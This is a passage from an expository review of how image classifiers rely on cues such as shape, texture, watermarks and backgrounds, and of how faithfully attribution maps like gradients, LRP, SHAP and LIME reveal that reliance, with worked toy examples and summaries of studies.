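| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional neural networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

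The 28% and the 80% are hard to compare because the two edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, shuffling left 18% of the pictures' edge structure, while the filter left 52% of their texture. The network might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed all the texture. Comparisons within a column are safer because people and networks received the same edit. After shuffling, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%.

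To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original pictures as 1:

retained accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 100% to 50%, the rescaled value is 0, rather than the 0.5 a simple ratio would give, because the network is doing no better than guessing. On this scale, networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when the researchers disrupted shape. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

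### Preference and dependence

A cue-conflict test and a suppression test can give opposite results for the same network without either being wrong. The toy network with the score 3 × colour + shape follows colour in every conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. But if a suppression test fades colour to grey, so that colour counts as 0, the score is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and the network still classifies every picture correctly.

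The conflict test measures *preference*, meaning which feature determines the network's answer when two features indicate different classes. Suppressing a feature instead measures *dependence*, or how much accuracy the network loses without it. In ordinary photographs a cat's shape and fur indicate the same class, so a preference for texture may have little effect on accuracy, but it can change the answer when shape and texture conflict.

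The studies also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape, and suggest that the networks in the conflict experiment were responding to such contours. If so, part of the dispute is about whether to call medium-sized patterns texture or shape.

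Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches for relying on ratios. A network that outputs the shape's class for 8% of images and the texture's class for 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%, although the first recognises very little. When CNNs could output any ImageNet class, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of the original cue-conflict images on average, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters.

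Kim and colleagues therefore made new images that show shape or texture as purely as possible. They score a network by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class in its ordered list of answers, so a correct first choice counts as 1 and a correct second choice as 1/2. They calculate this score separately for shape and texture, and define texture preference as texture's share of the total. For a standard ResNet-50, it was 0.49 on the new images and 0.77 on the old ones. Recognising a texture when nothing competes with it is a different task from following it against a conflicting shape, so the new figure does not simply correct the old one.

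Researchers disagree less about causes. On all the accounts here, convolution alone does not determine whether a network uses shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues raised a network's shape bias from 22% to 81% by changing its training pictures. Burgert and colleagues found that modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained under local shuffling. They also cite Hermann and colleagues' finding that texture bias comes mainly from the training objective and how the training pictures are altered. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) emphasises how reliable simple cues are early in training.

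### Overinterpretation

In 2021, Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of an image that a network needs. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, f_c is the network's probability for class c, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99.

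Carter and colleagues masked the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until 5% remained, or about 51 of 1,024. ResNet20 scored 92.5% on both the full pictures and the masked ones. Four people who tried to classify pictures masked this way were right 19.2% of the time. The researchers call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

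To test whether the remnants reflect real patterns in the dataset, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on remnants. These networks also reached 92.5% accuracy on remnants of the test pictures. New networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50%. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in CIFAR-10.

This may overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. The original network had access to the whole picture when the researchers selected the pixels, for both training and test pictures. The positions of the selected pixels may therefore reveal that network's answer, and a new network could learn from those positions. Random pixels cannot reveal the answer this way, so the 50% figure is a more reliable measure of how much information a twentieth of a picture contains. It is still five times better than guessing.

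The experiment shows less about what the original network relies on in a complete picture. The remnant is enough for the network when everything else is masked, but other parts of the picture might be enough too. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 with different starting weights reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues infer that a network can learn many different patterns that all solve CIFAR-10. The masked pictures are also unlike anything these networks trained on, so the search may partly have found quirks in how one network responds to masking.

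On ImageNet, some of the pixel subsets are easier to interpret. For a picture of a pizza, the pixels that were enough for the classification lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For traffic lights, they included sky.

### Cues that persist inside the network

The subtitle of Wang and Lu's November 2026 study, which says that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", refers to removal inside the network. It does not imply that cutting a watermark out of a picture leaves the watermark's effect in place.

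The researchers ran each network twice, once on an image with a cue and once on a matched copy without it. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the second run. The measure of success was

W_l = [z_c(x) − z_c(after replacement at layer l)] / [z_c(x) − z_c(x∖q)]

W_l is 1 if the replacement has the same effect as removing the cue from the image, and 0 if it has no effect. In early layers, the replacement largely worked. In later layers, W_l fell and stayed low for 86–93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network. This happened at a median of 57–66% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread beyond its original location, so replacing the activations at that location no longer undid it.

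These percentages apply only to cues that affected the score, because Wang and Lu kept a pair only if removing the cue lowered the score by more than a set amount. They also discarded pairs in which the removal had failed or visibly damaged the rest of the picture. The result means that a position in a late layer is a poor guide to where in the picture the information came from. It does not undermine tests that edit the image itself, since the effect of such an edit is the standard for W_l.

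### When either cue is enough

If a classifier follows the rule "red or circle", changing only the colour or only the shape of a red circle doesn't change its answer. Researchers have to change both, turning it into a blue square.

Alavi found a milder version of this in photographs. The pictures showed birds on land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark, and both the background and the watermark usually matched the type of bird. A ResNet-50 scored 98.9% on in-distribution pictures. Misleading cues had these effects:

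| Misleading cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Watermark only | 97.3% |
| Background only | 91.9% |
| Both | 66.5% |

Tested alone, the watermark seems almost harmless. Combined with a misleading background, it costs another 25 points.

A simple additive model explains the pattern. Suppose the object contributes 3 to the margin and each of two shortcuts contributes 2, for a total of 7. A shortcut that points to the wrong class contributes −2. The margin is 3 with one misleading shortcut, so the answer is still correct, but it falls to −1 with two, and the answer is wrong. Making either shortcut misleading on its own lowers the margin by 4 without changing the predicted class, so a test based on the margin would detect reliance on both.

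Alavi put eight redundant shortcuts into pictures of cats and dogs. A test based on changed predictions detected none of them in three of five training runs, while a test based on the margin detected all eight.

Even measuring the margin can fail to reveal a feature the classifier uses. Under a strict "red or circle" rule, a red circle, a blue circle and a red square would all get exactly the same score, so changing only the color or only the shape of a red circle would have no effect. In Alavi's experiment with four shortcuts, adding up the effects of single changes predicted the effects of joint changes very accurately, but this may not hold for other networks. The only sure method is to test every combination of features, which requires 4 versions of each picture for two features and 256 for eight.

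### Artefacts of editing

An edited picture may differ from anything in the training data, in which case the training data do not determine how a network should respond. In the toy dataset, the rules "class 1 if red or a circle, otherwise class 2" and "class 2 if blue and a square, otherwise class 1" agree on every red or blue figure. But a grey square belongs to class 2 under the first rule and class 1 under the second. Accuracy on grey figures is therefore 100% for the first and 50% for the second, even though both rules use colour and shape in the same way on pictures without grey. Repainting a figure in a colour from the training set avoids this problem.

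Such a clean replacement is seldom possible in photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling a picture creates a visible grid of blocks, which may itself affect a network, whatever happens to the shape. Some networks may also cope well because they were trained on images with similar alterations, such as blanked-out squares.

A good control applies the same operation to the picture without changing the feature's relation to the class, as Xiao and colleagues did with same-class backgrounds. When Alavi's experiments initially used minor pixel changes as the comparison, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, counted as evidence of a shortcut. None did when the comparison used the same operation as the edit under test.

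An edit can also fail to change the feature, which makes reliance look weaker than it is. Alavi used an image generator to replace backgrounds and a second model to check the results. Only 14–43% of the edits that passed the check had changed the type of background. A network trained to generate its own edits made the opposite error. It painted over the object, and an automatic checker still accepted 79–92% of those pictures. Some features cannot be isolated. For example, a colour cast over the whole picture, one of the shortcuts that Dembinsky and colleagues tested, also changes the object's colours.

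### Features nobody has thought of

All five tests require someone to choose what to change. In Alavi's pictures with eight shortcuts, further training on images in which four of them varied at random did not protect the network against the other four. When only those other four were misleading, its accuracy was 42 points lower than before the extra training. Until then, the network had also used the first four, which helped outweigh the misleading ones. A network can therefore pass the tests for every shortcut on a list and still depend heavily on one that isn't listed.

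Researchers can partly automate the search. Alavi's program compares pictures that a network gets wrong, or barely gets right, with those it classifies most confidently. Language models suggest how the two groups differ, and the program tests each suggestion by editing pictures. In the bird photographs, it identified both the background and the watermark, though in one run it found the watermark only after dealing with the background.

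This approach depends on pictures in which a shortcut fails or at least leaves the network less confident. The original toy dataset has no such pictures, so any that are harder for a colour-based network to classify differ from the easy ones only in size and position.

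## What saliency and attribution maps show about the decision basis

To test a classifier by changing its images, someone must first suspect a feature, but with an attribution map, people can look for high scores in places they didn't expect. Researchers noticed the tag in the horse pictures this way. Whether these maps reliably show the decision basis depends on what their scores measure, which differs between methods.

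### How the methods work

The simplest map is the input gradient. Backpropagation normally calculates how the loss changes with each weight, but it can also calculate how a class's score f changes with each pixel x_i:

gradient_i = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

These maps are often noisy. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes several attempts to make them clearer. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network.

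Integrated gradients compares the picture with a baseline x′, often a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the picture, then multiplies by the total change in the pixel:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores for all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is known as *completeness*.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse maps, works back one layer at a time. Each unit in a layer divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. One common version uses the rule

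R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (Σ_k a_k w_kj + ε)] R_j

where a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0 and ReLU activations, the result is the same as the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value.

Grad-CAM uses the grids that the filters of a late convolutional layer produce. It gives each grid A_k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and then adds up the weighted grids:

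map = max(0, Σ_k weight_k A_k)

Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 3 to a filter that responds to red and a weight of 1 to a filter that responds to curved edges. If both filters output 1 where the red circle is, the map shows 3 + 1 = 4 there. The map shows where the evidence came from, but not that most of it was colour.

The remaining methods treat the network as a black box and change its input. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how much the score falls. LIME switches random selections of patches off and fits a linear formula to the results. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give its scores as the coefficients v that minimise

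average of π(z) [f(x_z) − v·z]² + λ‖v‖²

Here z lists which patches are on (1) or off (0), x_z is the resulting picture, π(z) gives more weight to pictures close to the original, and λ sets the penalty on large coefficients.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, with the pixels or patches as players and the network's output as the payoff. For M features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

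The sum runs over every order R in which the features could be added. S_R is the set of features added before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S have their actual values.

### One red circle, six methods

The differences show up even with two inputs, colour and shape. Colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. One network calculates 3 × colour + shape. Another follows the rule "red or circle" by calculating min(1, (colour + shape + 2)/2), which is 0 for a blue square and 1 for everything else. The table gives the scores for colour and shape in a picture of a red circle. Methods that need a baseline or a replacement use a blue square, and LIME weights all four combinations equally with no penalty.

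| Method | 3 × colour + shape | "Red or circle" | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | How fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly |
| LRP (ε = 0) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | The feature's share of the output under the backward rule |
| Integrated gradients | 6, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | The feature's share of the difference from the baseline, along a straight line |
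| Occlusion | 6, 2 | 0, 0 | The fall in output when only this feature is replaced |
| LIME | 6, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | The feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation |
| SHAP | 6, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | The average effect of adding the feature, over both orders |

For the first network, every method gives colour three times the score of shape. For the second, half the methods score both features zero, and the other half give them equal credit. All the scores are calculated correctly. The zeros occur because replacing the colour alone leaves the output unchanged. The other methods give equal credit because the output differs by 1 from the output for a blue square, and this difference has to be split equally between two symmetrical features.

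A reader would misinterpret these values by concluding from the zeros that the network ignores colour, or from the 0.5 that repainting the circle blue would lower the output by half a point.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A map is *plausible* if it highlights what a person expects the network to use, and *faithful* if it highlights what the network relies on. A map can have either property without the other. If a network recognises horses by a tag in the image, a map highlighting the horse would be plausible but unfaithful, and a map highlighting the tag would be faithful but implausible.

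Plausible maps can persuade people to trust a classifier. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the map marked the same tissue she considers cancerous. High accuracy makes misplaced trust more likely, because it already leads people to assume that the network bases its decisions on the object.

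For years, researchers also chose between methods partly by how their maps looked. Chaszczewicz notes that the paper introducing SmoothGrad evaluated maps only by eye, because there were no known correct maps to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues object that although SmoothGrad's maps are less noisy and easier to read, nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth.

### Maps for networks that had to use an alteration

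To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues used the 70 bird classifiers whose accuracy of over 95% on randomly flipped labels showed that they relied on the watermark, blur or other alteration. They measured the share of each map that fell in the region the alteration could change:

attribution share = Σ|s_i| inside the region / Σ|s_i| over the whole picture

where s_i is the score of pixel i. A faithful map should have a share close to 100%, and a random map's share would equal the region's share of the picture's area.

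SHAP did best of the five methods (input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), but its average share was only 69%, for regions that covered an average of 40% of the picture. Its success depended heavily on the type of alteration. The maps also tended to work better when a watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction.

The 100% standard is strict for small regions, because faint scores add up over a large background. Suppose the region covers 5% of the picture and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest. Its share would be only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%, even though anyone looking at the map would see it clearly. A low share does not always mean that a person would miss the alteration.

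Two further experiments are less exposed to this objection because they compare maps with one another. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must rely more on the alteration, so the attribution share should also rise. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations. The researchers also varied how visible the alterations were. Again, only SHAP on watermarks showed a clear pattern. It attributed less to faint watermarks, which are the ones people most need help finding.

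Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using an attribution method on a real network, developers train networks that are guaranteed to rely on certain features and check that the method highlights those features.

### Shortcuts that nobody expects

Detecting a shortcut is harder for a user who doesn't know about it than for a researcher who planted it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the user's situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

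The researchers tested whether each network relied on the signal by adding it to pictures that the network had not assigned to that class. They called a network "spurious" if it then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the class, and "normal" only if the share stayed below 10% for every signal and class. They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

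The maps revealed visible signals when the researchers knew what to look for. On the hand X-rays, maps for networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a reference map that highlighted only the tag. All the methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

False alarms were a serious problem because the gradient maps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. On the dog pictures, the maps of a spurious network had a similarity of 0.71 to the tag-only reference, while those of a normal network, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.76. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not tell which kind of network had produced the map.

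The researchers also compared the two kinds of network on pictures without the signal, which may be the only kind an unsuspecting user has. They conclude that the maps gave no reliable warning, but the figures are less clear-cut. For the tag, the maps from spurious and normal networks had similarities of only 0.32–0.42 under three of the four methods, so they did look different. However, a user with one network has no normal one to compare it with, and would not know which differences mattered.

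Finally, 200 people rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. For spurious networks, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The median fell below 3 only in the group given both the warning and a different tool, TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to concepts the user names. The maps may have made people more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the spurious networks.

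Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than these measures suggest. They first showed that one of the similarity scores hardly separates good maps from useless ones, since an artificial set of perfect maps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. Then, for each planted artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. In place of a human user, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using maps from 70 networks of each kind.

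On maps from the remaining networks, this classifier was right 72–83% of the time for simple drawn shapes, where guessing would give 50%. It could even use pictures without an artefact, from classes never paired with one, and was right on 69% of these when the artefact was a stripe. A perfect map of such a picture would highlight the shape for both kinds of network, so the classifier must have relied on subtler differences, which Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often cannot see.

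This result shows that the maps depend on what a network has learned. It is weaker evidence that they can expose an *unknown* shortcut. The classifier learned from labelled maps of 140 networks, and each artefact required a new classifier, so someone who could produce those networks would already know what to test for.

### The watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the usual reading of these maps in *Feature salience*. When a map highlights a watermark, people tend to conclude that the network learned to use it. Clark and colleagues asked how the map would look if the network had not learned to use the watermark.

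They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three datasets. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third set had no watermarks. They trained CNNs on each set, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights, and tested every network on all three kinds of image. The table gives the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study:

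| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks relied on the watermark. The second group did equally well on all three test sets, so the watermark made little difference to its performance.

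Next, the researchers made two versions of each test picture, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. For each map they calculated

relative importance = average score in the watermark's area / average score over the picture

If maps reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the networks trained on confounded images. But in all three groups, it was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. Among networks trained on confounded or balanced images, the presence of the watermark explained 61–70% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, and the choice of training set explained 2–3%.

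When the researchers included the networks trained without watermarks, the watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation and the training set 8–31%. Most of that increase arose because these networks had the highest scores in the watermark's area, even though they had never been trained on one.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly highlight bright or sharply outlined parts of the picture. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, produced similar maps. They then reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed as well as before, but the watermark now received less than its usual share under SHAP and one version of LRP. The formula for integrated gradients suggests why some methods behave like this. It multiplies the gradient by the pixel's distance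 from the baseline, so with a baseline of zeros, pixels can get high scores just because their values are high.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on confounded images fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when they were tested on balanced ones, a much larger drop than with the watermark. Yet for four of the five methods, the score of the lightness channel still depended mainly on how bright the test picture was. The exception, deconvolution, responded to changes in brightness only for networks that had learned to use them.

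The study compares maps with what the networks had learned, which is not quite the same as what they relied on. A network trained without watermarks can still react to one. The networks in the last row of the table seem to have done so, because their AUROC fell from 0.90 without watermarks to 0.85 on the confounded pictures. Some of their high scores may therefore have been faithful. This objection is weaker for the balanced networks, whose performance barely changed but whose maps looked almost the same as those of the confounded networks.

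The researchers used one type of CNN and each method's default settings, and they did not control for what the cats and dogs themselves contributed. The ratio was slightly but consistently higher for confounded networks than for balanced ones, so training did affect the maps somewhat, but the difference would be useless for judging a single picture. The evidence that the horse classifier relied on the tag therefore comes from the edited pictures, not from the heat map.

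### Suppressor variables

Responding to a region may help a network classify an image even if that region contains no information about the class by itself. Suppose the toy pictures are photographs taken under a lamp whose reddish light varies. The measured redness of the figure is x₁ = s + d, where s is its true colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and d is the effect of the lamp. The measured redness of the grey background depends only on the lamp, so x₂ = d. A network can recover the true colour exactly by calculating x₁ − x₂.

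The background is then a *suppressor*, meaning it has no statistical relationship with the label but helps the network remove a disturbance from a feature that has one. For a red figure with d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives scores of 3 and −2, so the background receives 40% of the attribution by absolute size.

Haufe and colleagues regard this as an error. They argue that people use maps to find features linked to the label, so a score should be significantly above zero only if such a link exists. Gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all fail this standard. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that a map does not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder such as the hospital in the pneumonia data. Relying on the hospital made the network worse elsewhere, but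 subtracting the lamp makes it more reliable. A developer who saw the map highlight the background and trained the network to ignore it would therefore lower its accuracy.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend the opposing view that, for most uses, an attribution method should describe the model. They were writing about correlated features in general, not replying to Haufe. They compare two ways of calculating v(S) in the Shapley formula. The interventional way breaks the correlations between known and unknown features, while the observational way keeps them, so a known feature can also provide information about the unknown ones.

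The choice makes a large difference on the original toy dataset. For a network that outputs only the colour, +1 or −1, and a picture of a red circle, the interventional version gives shape 0 and colour 1. The observational version gives each feature 0.5, even though the network ignores shape, because every circle in the dataset is red and so knowing the shape alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1.

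Chen and colleagues found that interventional and observational scores suited different purposes. For a model that predicted loan defaults, changing the features with the highest interventional scores lowered the predicted risk much faster than changing those with the highest observational scores. When they searched 1,000 candidate genes for the 40 that determined a simulated drug response, they found more of the 40 with the observational ranking.

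*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates the same two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the target, and argues for requiring the second. Influence on the decision is the relevant meaning for a question about the decision basis. Repainting the background without changing the figure's pixels changes the lamp network's output, so the network relies on the background and a map that highlights it is correct.

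Haufe and colleagues respond that turning up the lamp changes the figure and the background together and leaves the output the same, so they question whether it makes sense to say a model "uses" such a feature at all. The disagreement is partly about whether to consider an edit to some of the pixels or a change in the scene that produced them. Either way, a highlighted background in an attribution map isn't evidence that the network treats the background as a sign of the class.

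Correcting for suppressors can also introduce an error. The Pattern method, one such correction, replaces each weight of a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the lamp example, the background's covariance with the output is zero, as intended. But in the original toy dataset, shape and colour vary together perfectly, so shape would get the same score as colour even though the network uses only colour. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the method to non-linear networks and report that it outperformed other methods on pictures of simple block shapes in correlated noise. Their reference maps marked the shapes that determined the label, so the test measures how well a method finds informative pixels, which need not be the pixels a network relies on.

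### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what some maps can reveal about any sufficiently flexible model. The theorem covers methods that are both complete, like integrated gradients and SHAP, and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

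Suppose a user wants to know from a feature's score whether the output would change if the feature changed a little. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly saying yes, and specificity the chance of correctly saying no, each for the model on which the user's rule does worst. For any rule based only on the attribution scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

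An example shows why. Suppose the only feature is the redness of a figure, which ranges from 0 to 1, and that redness is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the picture. One network's output rises from 0 to 1 as redness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Another network's output stays at 0 until redness reaches 0.8, then climbs steeply to reach 1 at full redness. By completeness, the feature's score equals f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both networks. But slightly reducing the redness of this picture has no effect on the first network's output and a large effect on the second's.

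The proof generalises this trick. A flexible model can behave in any way near the picture and still produce any attribution score, because its behaviour elsewhere can adjust the score. The theorem requires only that the models can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can, and that the baseline lies partly outside the range of changes the user cares about.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might still work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of several datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effect of changing one feature little better than guessing would. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test changed single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so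 it does not show that maps are equally uninformative about larger regions.

For small enough changes to the input, the gradient always gives the right answer, because it measures how the output responds to such changes. Most methods are also correct for linear models, as in the first column of the table for the red circle. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model many times, for instance by replacing a suspected watermark with different values and recording the output.

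*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon effect. If retraining on the red circles and blue squares sometimes produces a network that uses colour and sometimes one that uses shape, a faithful ranking has to change with the network. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the networks or leave colour and shape unranked. This doesn't prevent someone from auditing one particular network, because the ranking should change when the decision basis does.

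### Deletion and retraining scores

Researchers often have no network with a known decision basis, so they score a map by removing the pixels it ranks highest, a method called deletion or pixel flipping. If the network's output or accuracy falls quickly, they consider the map faithful.

Testing a map by removing features one at a time fails when the features are redundant. For a network that follows the rule "red or circle", a correct map of a red circle attributes the output to both features, but removing only one doesn't change the output. Zhou and colleagues point out that whichever feature is removed first will therefore appear useless. The output falls only when the second is removed, so that feature appears to be solely responsible for it.

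ROAR ("remove and retrain") tries to avoid testing a network on edited pictures that are unfamiliar to it. It removes the pixels that the attribution map ranks highest from every picture in the dataset, trains a new network on the edited pictures and measures how far accuracy falls.

Retraining solves one problem but changes what the test measures. Suppose a network classifies the toy pictures by colour alone, and a map correctly identifies colour. ROAR would turn all the figures grey and train a new network, which would learn to use shape and score 100%. Because accuracy would not fall, the correct map would get the worst possible score. ROAR measures whether another feature in the dataset can replace the one removed, while the map describes which feature the original network used.

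Haufe and colleagues add that these scores improve when a map highlights suppressors, since removing the background in the lamp example makes the classifier worse. That is the correct result if the aim is to find what the model relies on, but it also means that a good deletion score does not show whether a highlighted feature is related to the class. Methods such as occlusion and SHAP have an additional advantage on these tests because they are themselves based on removing features.

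### Training a network to produce the right map

If maps showed reliably what a network relies on, developers could use them to correct it. *Explanation-guided training* adds a penalty to the loss whenever the map departs from a mask that a person has drawn around the object:

loss = classification loss + λ × (mismatch between map and mask)

Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether this changes the decision basis or only the map. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole picture. They measured accuracy on pictures in which the shortcut was random.

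Two of the researchers' training methods acted on the gradient map. One penalised scores outside the clothing, and the other pulled the map towards the clothing's outline. They moved up to 14 percentage points of the attribution onto the object, on average, but raised average accuracy on the shifted pictures by at most 1.6 points. Even this comparison favoured the methods, because the researchers had chosen the value of λ that gave the highest accuracy on those pictures.

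A third method used the same masks but did not use the map. It also trained the network on pictures that showed only the clothing. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for the coloured square and for strongly predictive backgrounds, which a mask can remove. It helped less with the colour cast, which covers the clothing too.

The improvement in the maps was also partly specific to the method the training targeted. Maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are also computed from gradients, improved similarly. Maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less, and less consistently, as one would expect if the training had changed the gradients more than it changed what the classifier bases its decisions on.

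Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A map that highlights the object is at least weak evidence that the network relies on the object before training with the penalty, but afterwards it may show only that the penalty worked.

Deletion tests would not have identified the better training method either. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made the ResNet-18 networks rely more on the clothing and classify shifted pictures more accurately, but the deletion-based scores of all six explanation methods fell.

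## What easy tasks can and cannot show

To check an attribution method, researchers need a network whose decision basis they already know. Many look for one on an *easy task*, where ordinary networks reach near-perfect test accuracy, such as telling red circles from blue squares or classifying handwritten digits. A near-perfect score reveals less about which features a network uses when more features in the pictures would each be enough to achieve it.

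### Two kinds of easy task

In a *one-feature task*, a single known feature decides the label and nothing else in the picture helps predict it. The toy dataset becomes a one-feature task if the designers label each figure by shape and colour it red or blue at random. Without shape, a classifier would be right half the time, so one with 99% accuracy must change its answer on at least 49% of the pictures if someone replaces the shape with something uninformative. Colour hardly affects its answers: because colour is unrelated to the label, giving each figure the colour of another, randomly chosen figure changes at most 2 × (1 − 0.99), or 2%, of them.

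In a *redundant task*, several features are each enough to predict the label. The original dataset is a redundant task, so 99% accuracy on it doesn't show how much a classifier relies on colour or on shape. Many standard easy tasks are closer to this kind. For example, a handwritten 0 differs from a 1 in its outline, its width, the amount of ink and whether the middle of the picture is empty.

### The argument for easy tasks

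Four premises support the use of easy tasks in research on explanation methods:

- The pictures are simple enough for their designers to list every feature that could inform the label.
- A network that makes almost no mistakes is not confused, so if an explanation of its predictions is poor, the explanation method is at fault.
- Small networks train quickly, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times.
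- A method that fails in a simple case has lost its claim to work in general.

All four have something to them, but each also faces a serious objection.

### A hidden cue in the closed-contour task

The task with closed and open outlines shows that designers can list only the features they think of. Funke and colleagues generated the pictures in pairs, one open and one closed, with identical distracting lines, so that closedness would be the only difference. Each main outline had three to nine straight segments and was either closed or had a gap of 20 to 50 pixels. Each picture also had 10 to 25 distracting lines around the outline, each made of one or two segments.

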